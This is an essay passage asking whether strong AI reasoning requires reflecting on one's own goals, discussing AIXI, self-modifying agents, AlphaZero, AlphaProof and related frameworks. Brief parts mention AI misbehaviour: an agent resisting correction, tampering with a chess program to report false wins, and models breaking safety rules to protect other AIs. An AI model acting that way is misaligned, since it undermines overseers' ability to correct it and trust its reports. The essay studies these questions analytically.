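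GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 in solving novel problems, and 0 in storing new long-term memories. A person with those scores would be an excellent mathematician with profound amnesia. GPT-5 is dated now, but its scores are a real example of abilities dissociating in an AI system. We know roughly why this happened. Using the model didn't change its weights, so it had no built-in way to keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Goal reflection doesn't obviously depend on a single component in this way.

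The abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list do not include reflecting on one's own goals. Their planning tests give the system a goal, such as visiting three cities in 14 days and meeting a friend on the way. Their theory of mind tests measure the ability to work out what other people think and want. GPT-5 got full marks on these, but that doesn't show whether it could apply the same skill to itself. The listed ability closest to self-monitoring is avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), but a system could do well on this simply by knowing more.

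Critics have mostly objected to how Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing should get so much credit for its other abilities, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores other ways of averaging. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores before taking the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would bring its total to zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that both the weights and the way human tests are adapted to machines are discretionary. Changing the weights wouldn't account for goal reflection, because none of the ten scores measures it, so a system could get 100% without having that ability.

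The other framework is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties and, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, separates metacognition from reasoning. Metacognition here includes knowing one's limitations, estimating how likely an answer is to be correct, and noticing and correcting errors, which is mostly self-monitoring. Burnell and Kelly (2026), announcing the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, list metacognition among the five faculties that most need new tests. Some experiments already measure self-monitoring in language models, but there is no standard test yet.

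Three items in DeepMind's taxonomy come close to goal reflection:

- *Knowledge of behavioural patterns* means knowing one's own tendencies. A system could know what it tends to do and still be wrong about the goal behind it.
- *Goal setting and maintenance* means choosing goals and sticking to them in order to organise one's actions. A system could do this with instrumental goals and never consider what they were for.
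- *Conflict resolution* includes choosing between contradictory goals. A system with a fixed ranking of its goals could do this without evaluating them.

None of them requires a system to know its final goals or ask whether they are worth having. Burnell and colleagues also leave a system's propensities, such as its alignment with human values, to other kinds of evaluation. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A study of propensities could miss goal reflection because it is an ability, and the taxonomy of abilities leaves out the system's values, which goal reflection concerns. An early definition of artificial general intelligence, from a 2007 book that Burnell and colleagues quote, did require "a reasonable degree of self-understanding".

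Burnell and colleagues list metacognition and reasoning as separate faculties, but they say that the faculties in their taxonomy overlap and build on one another. They classify faculties by what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses, so the separate listing isn't evidence that the two are separate in AI systems. The taxonomy is a plan for measuring abilities, and only the measurements could show whether a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

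### From human brains to trained networks

Evidence from humans suggests that abilities which usually occur together don't always do so. People can keep a high IQ but lose the ability to manage their lives, and they can perform a simple task normally but judge their own performance badly. So the fact that brilliant people can usually reflect on their goals is a weak argument that an AI must be able to do the same.

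It is much harder to argue in the other direction, from patients to an AI that reasons brilliantly but can't reflect on its goals. One problem is that the patients had grown up before their brains were damaged. EVR became an accountant while his brain was intact, so his case shows that he could keep his skills after the damage, but not that he could have acquired them without the part he lost. A child with the same injury might have learned less. For AI, we need to know about both keeping and acquiring skills, because removing part of a finished network resembles a brain injury, while training a network that never learns to reflect is more like growing up without the ability.

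Another problem is that training doesn't force a neural network to divide up its work as a brain does. Surgeons could remove a tumour and leave EVR's reasoning largely intact because different regions of the brain do partly different work. A network might use the same weights to find errors in a proof and to examine its goals, in which case damaging one ability would damage the other. Or it might keep the two abilities further apart than a brain does. Burnell and colleagues themselves expect that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to AI, and that AI systems will have abilities people lack.

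Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of reasoning and a great deal of reflection on goals, often by the same people. A model might therefore learn the two together, but it could also learn to write convincingly about goals in general without learning anything about its own.

The methods of the human studies apply to AI better than their results do. Researchers can disable part of a network, check that it still solves problems as well as before, and then test whether it can still judge its own answers, much as the lesion studies did. They can also repeat the experiment on identical copies of the network, which is impossible with human patients. To study reflection on goals in the same way, they would need a test for it, and they could start with models they have given a known goal.

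## Whether an ideal reasoner needs a model of itself

The designer of a formal model of an agent writes the agent's goal into the definition, so theorists know the goal and can sometimes prove what the agent must be able to represent. The most famous such model is AIXI, the ideal agent in the first step of Armstrong's argument. Its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, by a formal measure of how well an agent does across a very wide range of environments. AIXI has no representation of itself or its goal, which makes it the clearest formal example of powerful reasoning without goal reflection.

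### How AIXI works

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. The last cycle is *m*. AIXI chooses its action with the formula

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The round brackets after each max or Σ show what varies. The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, would output exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

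The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI starts with all possible programs and discards those whose output differs from what it has observed. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maximums represent planning. AIXI averages over the possible responses to each action and assumes it will follow each response with the best next action.

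Suppose one cycle is left, and only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so AIXI gives the shorter one four times the weight, which makes their probabilities 80% and 20%. Lever A pays 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.8. Lever B pays 3 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is only 0.6, so AIXI pulls lever A.

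AIXI receives its rewards from the environment, which in Hutter's chess example sends +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. AIXI learns to predict these numbers, but the instruction to maximize their sum is in its formula, which none of its hypotheses describes. AIXI therefore uses its goal without having any description of it, and it cannot evaluate whether the rewards are worth collecting. It also doesn't monitor its own reasoning, since it never miscalculates, and it has no internal states to report beyond the ones its formula uses.

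Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes its own algorithm. One of AIXI's programs could describe a laboratory containing a computer, and AIXI might learn to predict what a camera pointed at that computer would show. But nothing in the formula would connect that computer with AIXI's own choices.

AIXI is also an imperfect example of superhuman *abstract* reasoning. Logic isn't part of its design. Hutter suggests that AIXI would learn to reason logically if this helped it collect reward, but he presents this as still to be shown. Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on which universal computer runs the programs, because that determines which programs are short. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of this computer that make AIXI misbehave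 drastically.

The usual objection is that nobody could build AIXI. Hutter's longer introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback. He had described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess about the best action until it settled on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI isn't limit-computable by default, but that a version allowed to fall slightly short of the best result is.

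AIXI can consider every program because it has unlimited computing power. A physical reasoner has to decide what to think about, notice its mistakes and stop in time to act, and it might need a self-model to do so. Like the program that checks every possible string for a proof, AIXI shows only what is possible without limits on computation. Practical approximations exist, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. However, these are small games, and nothing that happens in them can damage the computer running the program.

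### The anvil problem

According to *Anvil Problem*, an online reference entry, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil" on its own head to see what happened. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an event in the outside world could change its own computations.

Suppose AIXI has ten cycles left and two buttons. The green button pays 1 point whenever AIXI presses it. The red button pays 5 points the first time, but it sends a current that destroys the computer running AIXI. Pressing green every time would earn 10 points, while pressing red would earn 5 and then nothing.

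AIXI has learned that the red button earns 5 points and the green one earns 1, and it has learned from a wiring diagram that pressing red burns out a certain computer. It calculates that pressing red once and then green nine times will earn 5 + 9 = 14 points, so it presses red. The mistake is in the later maximums of AIXI's formula. An earlier version of *Anvil Problem* explains that AIXI's definition assumes the agent will keep choosing the best action until the end, even if something has predictably destroyed it.

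AIXI would avoid the red button if it had enough evidence for one of its programs, which describes an environment where rewards stop after someone presses red. But an agent that knew its choices came from the computer wired to the button could work out the danger from the wiring diagram alone. AIXI needs evidence about rewards, and pressing the button to get the most direct evidence would destroy it.

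Some researchers think AIXI's mathematics contains something like an expectation of death. Some programs stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next can add up to less than 1. If it gives one possible observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.3, then 0.2 is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing 0.2 as AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying. Death then affects its choices in the same way as a state where the reward is 0 forever.

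This has an odd consequence for an agent that plans like AIXI but already knows its environment. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, making the range −1 to 0, death becomes as good as the best possible life, and the agent seeks it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions the interpretation, because there are no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the agent's hardware.

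Another suggestion is to teach AIXI to be careful. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that punishing AIXI after it has destroyed itself would be too late, but it also describes Hutter's proposal that a human supervisor lower the rewards as soon as AIXI starts to lift the anvil. This could well work for dangers that the supervisor recognises, since many people have believed that their minds were separate from their bodies and still kept out of the way of falling objects. But AIXI would remain certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, so it might need a separate lesson for each new kind of danger.

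To avoid the red button safely, an agent needs only a very limited self-model. It has to represent that its future choices depend on a particular piece of hardware. It can learn this from a diagram, without introspection, and it doesn't need to know what its goal is.

### What an agent inside the world needs

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what a theory of physical agents would have to explain, and compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees on a screen and influences only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. AIXI is this kind of agent. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed controller or screen, she is smaller than the world she has to model, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. She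 also has to reason about herself, because she can change or improve herself.

Researchers have tried to give AIXI some of what Emmy needs. One problem is that AIXI can't model another agent like itself, because its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment contained a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses would not include the true description of the environment.

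*Reflective AIXI* solves this problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and gives a random answer whenever a definite one would create a paradox. An agent with this device can treat itself and others like it as ordinary parts of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of this approach but consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

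A second variant, *Self-AIXI*, is uncertain about its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own behaviour and plans only one step ahead, relying on those predictions for later steps. This self-model covers the agent's behaviour but not its goals.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, in which a single universal predictor predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. They show that this predictor can fail to learn even an environment that just copies each action back to the agent, if someone chooses the actions to mislead it. It is unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever mislead it this way.

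None of these variants evaluates its goal. Each still receives rewards from outside and still maximises them.

Demski and Garrabrant describe one way that better reasoning about the world could force an agent to think about its goal, which they call an ontological crisis. An agent may have a goal about some kind of object and later discover a better theory of the world that doesn't include such objects. For example, an agent that wants to protect a river might adopt a physical theory that describes only particles. It then has to decide which arrangements of particles count as the river, and whether the river survives if engineers move it to a new bed. This requires goal knowledge and, if the original goal doesn't settle the answer, also something close to goal evaluation. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal is about a number that arrives through a fixed channel, and no discovery about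 the world changes what that number is.

### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent inside the world may find out how to rewrite its own program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when such an agent would keep its goal. In their model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's utility function from the next step onwards. An agent that doesn't want to change its goal chooses the same utility function again.

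In one of their examples, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that allows it to type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three possibilities:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then.
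- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self will choose the later actions.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the agent values each step 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it keeps its goal, it plays well and gets an average utility of 0.6 per step, which is worth 6. If it changes its goal, it no longer cares how it plays and gets only 0.1 per step by the original standard, which is worth 1. Counting from the next move, the three agents make these calculations:

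| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may change by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy will also be optimal by that function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect to gain from it. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

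AIXI made an ignorant agent's mistake with the red button by scoring the nine later presses as though its current policy would still be choosing them. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed to stand outside their environment are typically ignorant in this sense. But a self-model alone doesn't prevent this mistake, because an agent could represent the effects of self-modification and still leave them out when it values its options.

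The realistic chess player has to predict how a player with the new goal would behave to see that changing its goal is worth only 1, and how a player with its present goal would behave to get the 6. It must therefore have goal knowledge, meaning that it represents its present goal as something a future player might or might not have, in addition to using the goal to score outcomes. The result is weaker for a second model in the same paper, where the agent replaces its whole policy. That agent only has to predict what each policy would do and does not need a description of its goal.

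When the realistic agent compares goals, it follows a formal version of the goal-integrity argument, so it doesn't evaluate its own goal in the disputed sense. The hedonistic agent does change its final goal, but for the poor reason that the new one is easier to satisfy. An agent can therefore change its final goal without having evaluated it.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. They acknowledge too that the proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because this would change the agent's observations, not its utility function.

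### Whether general agents must model themselves

AIXI starts with an enormous set of hypotheses about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model, even if it learned only which actions work. The proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Users give the agent goals that consist of up to *n* subgoals in order, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's failure rate is at most δ, which means that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

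The proof is a recipe for extracting a model of the world from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We can give the robot a goal that it may achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than 30 times. If the robot has to show by its first action which of these it is aiming for, a competent robot's choice will reveal which it treats as more likely. We then repeat the question with 40, 50 and so on until the choice switches. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the recipe gives an estimate with an error of at most

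√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.075 when *n* is 101, and 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, contain no information about these probabilities.

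Earlier work assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions and shows that less capable agents must have a world model too.

The model in this theorem describes how the environment responds to actions. It can include the agent's body, since a robot's battery level or a broken arm could be part of the state. But the theorem doesn't require a model of the agent's reasoning. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy keeps running unchanged in every state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The second assumption rules out the anvil, because a permanently destroyed agent can't return to a working state. Without such assumptions, a general agent might well have to model its own hardware, but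 this theorem doesn't prove that it would.

The theorem also doesn't require goal knowledge, self-monitoring, introspection or goal evaluation. Somebody supplies the goal as an input, much like the prompts in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment, and the agent only has to act differently when it gets a different goal. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent plans with the model or knows, in any deeper sense, what it contains.

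### Deciding when to stop thinking

Unlike AIXI, a reasoner with limited time has to choose which calculations to do and when to stop. Reasoning about these choices is called metareasoning. The basic idea is that a calculation is worth doing if it is likely to improve the agent's decision enough to justify the time it takes.

In the earlier choice between a safe plan that makes 60 paperclips and a risky one that is equally likely to make 100 or none, expected utility favours the safe plan. If ten minutes' thought would reveal whether the risky plan will work, the agent would make 100 paperclips half the time and fall back on the safe plan's 60 the other half, for an average of 80. Thinking first would therefore gain it 80 − 60 = 20 paperclips, so it should do so only if the delay would lose it fewer than 20.

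For this calculation, the agent has to monitor its own thinking to estimate how much it will reveal and how long it will take. It measures everything in paperclips and, as in Arbital's example, never has to ask whether paperclips are worth making. An agent could be superb at metareasoning without a description of its goal, as long as it could score outcomes.

Even the self-monitoring can be crude. MC-AIXI-CTW uses a search method from computer Go that favors moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. This fixed rule divides up the search effort without needing a model of the program that follows it. An agent probably needs some rule like this, because if it had to calculate whether each calculation was worthwhile, it would also have to calculate whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on, and would never begin.

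Fixed rules are less helpful when the agent is considering a large change, such as getting ten times as much computing power. It can't work out in advance what it would conclude with the extra power, because if it could, it wouldn't need the power. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes that the agent learn a model of itself as part of its model of the environment, and use this self-model to judge such improvements. The agent might notice, for example, that it solved twice as many problems after its last upgrade. This is a self-model of performance, and it doesn't necessarily involve introspection, since an outside observer could keep the same record. A system that does mathematics might need such a model long before it needed to know its own goals.

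### Trusting one's own proofs

Logicians use "reflection" in yet another sense. Let *T* be a formal system for arithmetic, with axioms and rules of proof, and let □*P* mean that *T* proves the statement *P*. A mathematician who trusts *T* believes that whatever it proves is true, written as □*P* → *P* for every *P*.

*T* itself cannot prove all of these statements unless it is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant explain: if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* already proves *P*. For example, if *T* proved that its proofs of the false statement 0 = 1 could be trusted, it would also prove 0 = 1.

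A mathematician can get around this by building a stronger system, *T*⁺, which adds every statement □*P* → *P* to *T* as an axiom. These axioms are called a reflection principle. One of them is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since *T*⁺ also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves that *T* doesn't prove 0 = 1, and so that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent *T* can't prove this. *T*⁺ therefore proves more theorems than *T*, purely because it assumes that *T* is sound. *T*⁺ doesn't assume its own soundness, because that would make it inconsistent. To trust *T*⁺, the mathematician needs a third system, and so on without end.

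Here, representing its own reasoning lets a reasoner prove more mathematics. To move from *T* to *T*⁺, it has to represent its own rules and judge that they are reliable. Of the four abilities, this is closest to self-monitoring, though the reasoner trusts all its proofs at once instead of looking for errors in a particular one. The added axioms are about numbers and proofs, so the step requires no knowledge of goals. A human logician could also add the axioms to a theorem prover by hand, and then the program wouldn't need to judge whether its rules are reliable.

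Knowing its own program can also make an agent's decisions worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The problem arises from the claim that if the agent takes the $5, it earns $5, and if it takes the $10, it earns nothing. If the agent proved this claim, it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Because a proof of the claim would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove it. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

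A self-model solves the problem of the red button, but with one, an agent finds it much harder to work out what would happen if it acted differently. An agent like Alexei never has this difficulty, because its own choice isn't one of the facts it reasons about.

Löb's theorem also makes it difficult for an agent to trust a more capable successor or its own future self. We usually rely on our future selves without predicting exactly what they will do. For instance, someone visiting a new city plans the route but not every step. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the results of its own reasoning ends up inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put a task off forever, since it always expects to do it later.

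This kind of trust requires the agent to believe that its successor will reason well and pursue the same goals. The second belief requires goal knowledge, as in Salib's example of AI1. Without that knowledge, an agent with a perfect theory of self-trusting proof could be sure that its successor's theorems were true and still not know whether the successor was working for or against it.

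## Strong reasoners without goals of their own

Unlike AIXI, which is purely theoretical, the game-playing program AlphaZero runs on real computers. It plays chess better than any human but cannot examine its own goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company DeepMind built it. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone.

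### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move. It also produces a value *v*, which estimates how the game will end, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

The search tries out lines of play from the current position, 800 of them per move during training. It follows each line until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet, gets a value for that position from the network, and adds this value to the running average of every move along the line. At each step it prefers moves that have done well so far, moves the network considers likely, and moves it has rarely tried. A standard formula gives each move the score

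*Q* + *k* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *k* is a constant. Here are some invented numbers for three moves after 100 tries, with *k* = 1:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.26 |
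| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |

The search tries C next, although C looks worst, because one try is too few to judge it by. If C's average stays at −0.10, its score falls to 0.24 after four more tries, and the search goes back to A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move the search has tried most often.

The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. At the end of each game, the program applies the rules and records the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

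(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gives a position 0.6 and the game ends in a loss, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, whereas a forecast of −0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities **p** towards **π**, which records how often the search tried each move. This trains the network to predict, without searching, which moves the search would favour after exploring 800 lines. The last term keeps the weights small.

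AlphaZero's goal of winning comes from a scoring rule that turns a finished game into −1, 0 or 1. The rule is used in training and when the search reaches the end of a game, but the network cannot inspect it. For chess, the network's input consists of 119 grids of numbers, which describe such things as the pieces in the last eight positions and the right to castle, but not what a win is worth. If programmers swapped −1 and 1 in the scoring code and trained AlphaZero again, it would become an expert at losing, and neither version could notice anything odd about its aim.

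AlphaZero still has a goal as Ngo and colleagues define the term, because it chooses moves by predicting whether they lead to a favoured outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed for much the same reason. But AlphaZero has no goal knowledge. It predicts the result of the game, but nothing in it represents that result as what it is trying to achieve.

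In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Chess and shogi programs had already defeated human champions, so AlphaZero is almost certainly superhuman at both games. It also doesn't rely on brute-force search, unlike the program that checks every possible string for a proof. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

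However, AlphaZero's skill is very narrow. Silver and colleagues used a general training method, but they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof applies a similar method to mathematics, which is much closer to what people mean by abstract reasoning. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as a reinforcement learning system for formal mathematical reasoning. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

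Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is even. Lean displays this statement as what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's network, a language model, takes this display as input and suggests possible next steps. One is to write *a* as *r* + *r* and *b* as *s* + *s*, by the definition of even. Lean accepts this step and displays what is left, which is to find a number *t* such that *a* + *b* = *t* + *t*. Another suggestion might be to assume that *a* equals *b*, which Lean would reject because nothing justifies it. AlphaProof then proposes *t* = *r* + *s*, which leaves only arithmetic. When nothing remains to be proved, Lean accepts the proof.

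A hard theorem has too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, so AlphaProof uses a search modelled on AlphaZero's to select which partial proofs to extend. Training makes it more likely to propose steps like those in proofs that Lean accepts. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variations of the problem and trains on them until it can solve the original.

Lean users call the statement that remains to be proved "the goal". AlphaProof reads these goals and replaces them with simpler ones at every step, so it represents goals in this sense, but they are only instrumental. It produces proofs because its training code rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepted. It can also try to disprove a statement, because its designers had it attempt both, but it can't evaluate whether anybody needs the theorem.

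AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. So AlphaProof wasn't superhuman at mathematics, although *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) fairly presents it as progress in a domain with "boundless concepts".

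### General language models

General language models have since become the strongest systems at abstract reasoning. The 2025 gold-medal results came from general-purpose systems that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

Solving a new puzzle can involve working out a goal, as when a player has to discover what counts as winning in an unfamiliar game. But the game's designer sets that goal. A model could become excellent at working out such goals and still be wrong about what its own training had made it pursue.

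General language models can also discuss at length whether proving theorems is a good use of a life, and describe what they are trying to do. They might be repeating what people write, but unlike AlphaZero, they are not clear examples of reasoners that cannot reflect on goals.

### Whether the clear cases have to be narrow

AlphaZero is superhuman but narrow, AlphaProof is broader but not superhuman, and general language models are broad and strong but produce fluent text about goals. None of the three is clearly a broad, superhuman reasoner that can't reflect on its own goals.

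This could be an accident of how developers train general systems. So far, these systems have got their breadth from human writing, which is full of people explaining, defending and regretting their goals. AlphaZero learned from its own games, which contain none of this. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating the human drives in human writing might explain some behaviour that serves no user's goal, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. If developers could get the same breadth from a source without human purposes, such as an enormous library of formal proofs, they might produce a broad reasoner that never learned to reflect. Nobody has shown that this would work, and even AlphaProof started from a language model pre-trained on text.

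The link between strong reasoning and the ability to reflect on one's own goals could also be closer to a law. In the essay *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, the philosopher Doug Smith accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, but doubts that intelligence and imposed goals will stay separate as systems become more capable. He argues that judging options against a standard and judging the standard itself are the same operation applied to different targets. To keep a superhuman system from judging its own standards, its builders would need a general evaluator that could judge everything else, and they would have to preserve that single limit as the evaluator improved in every other way.

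Smith gives the examples of a doctor who tells patients they need a different procedure from the one they asked for, and a lawyer who tells a client that a lawsuit isn't worth winning. Both illustrate why we want expert systems to question the goals we give them. But the doctor presumably judges the procedure by its effect on the patient's health, which the patient wanted all along, so the doctor is questioning only an instrumental goal.

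AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the claim that an evaluator works equally well on any target. Its network can evaluate millions of board positions but not the aim of winning, which isn't a board position. This blind spot follows from the form of the input, so AlphaZero's designers didn't have to add it. A language model accepts any sentence as input, so it can be asked about the claim "winning is all that matters" as easily as about a chess move. Its designers would have to add a blind spot about goals on purpose, as in the proposals to train reflection away.

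Whether a system can reflect on its goals may depend less on how many subjects it covers than on whether it covers them in ordinary language. Formal mathematics is a very wide domain, and a system that could only read and write the proof language Lean could perhaps become superhuman across most of it while remaining, like AlphaZero, unable to reflect on its goals. It would need some way to choose which theorems to work on, but a fixed measure of usefulness might be enough. Nobody has suggested a restricted language rich enough for running a company or advising a government.

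### Drexler's AI services

Some researchers want to build very capable AI by separating reasoning from goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes picturing superintelligence as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, rather than as a single mind that pursues a goal. Together, these systems could automate nearly everything people do, including the research that produces better AI. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in his term corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

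A laboratory looking for a new antibiotic could use one AI service to search the literature, a second to predict how molecules fold and bind, a third to plan experiments within a budget, and a fourth to prove that the statistical method is sound. Each could be superhuman at its job without being given the laboratory's goal of curing infections or assessing whether to pursue it.

In Drexler's model, the collection of services is general, although each service may be as unable to reflect on its goals as AlphaZero is. Someone or something still has to decide which tasks the services should perform and notice when the project has gone off course. If people do this, they do the goal reflection, and the collection works only as fast as they can supervise it. If another service does it, that service has to keep working out what the problem is, like Müller and Cannon's general. The model therefore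 makes it plausible that most superhuman reasoning could happen without goal reflection, but leaves open whether the coordination could too.

In Drexler's picture, agents are useful products among many others, and AI development doesn't depend on them.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues go further and try to design a single, very general reasoner without any goals. They distinguish three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Their proposed Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, very limited affordances and no goal-directedness.

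It has two components. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Theories count for more if they fit the data and are simple, much as in AIXI, but nothing in the design maximises a reward. If P(*T*) is the weight of theory *T*, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X* is

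P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*).

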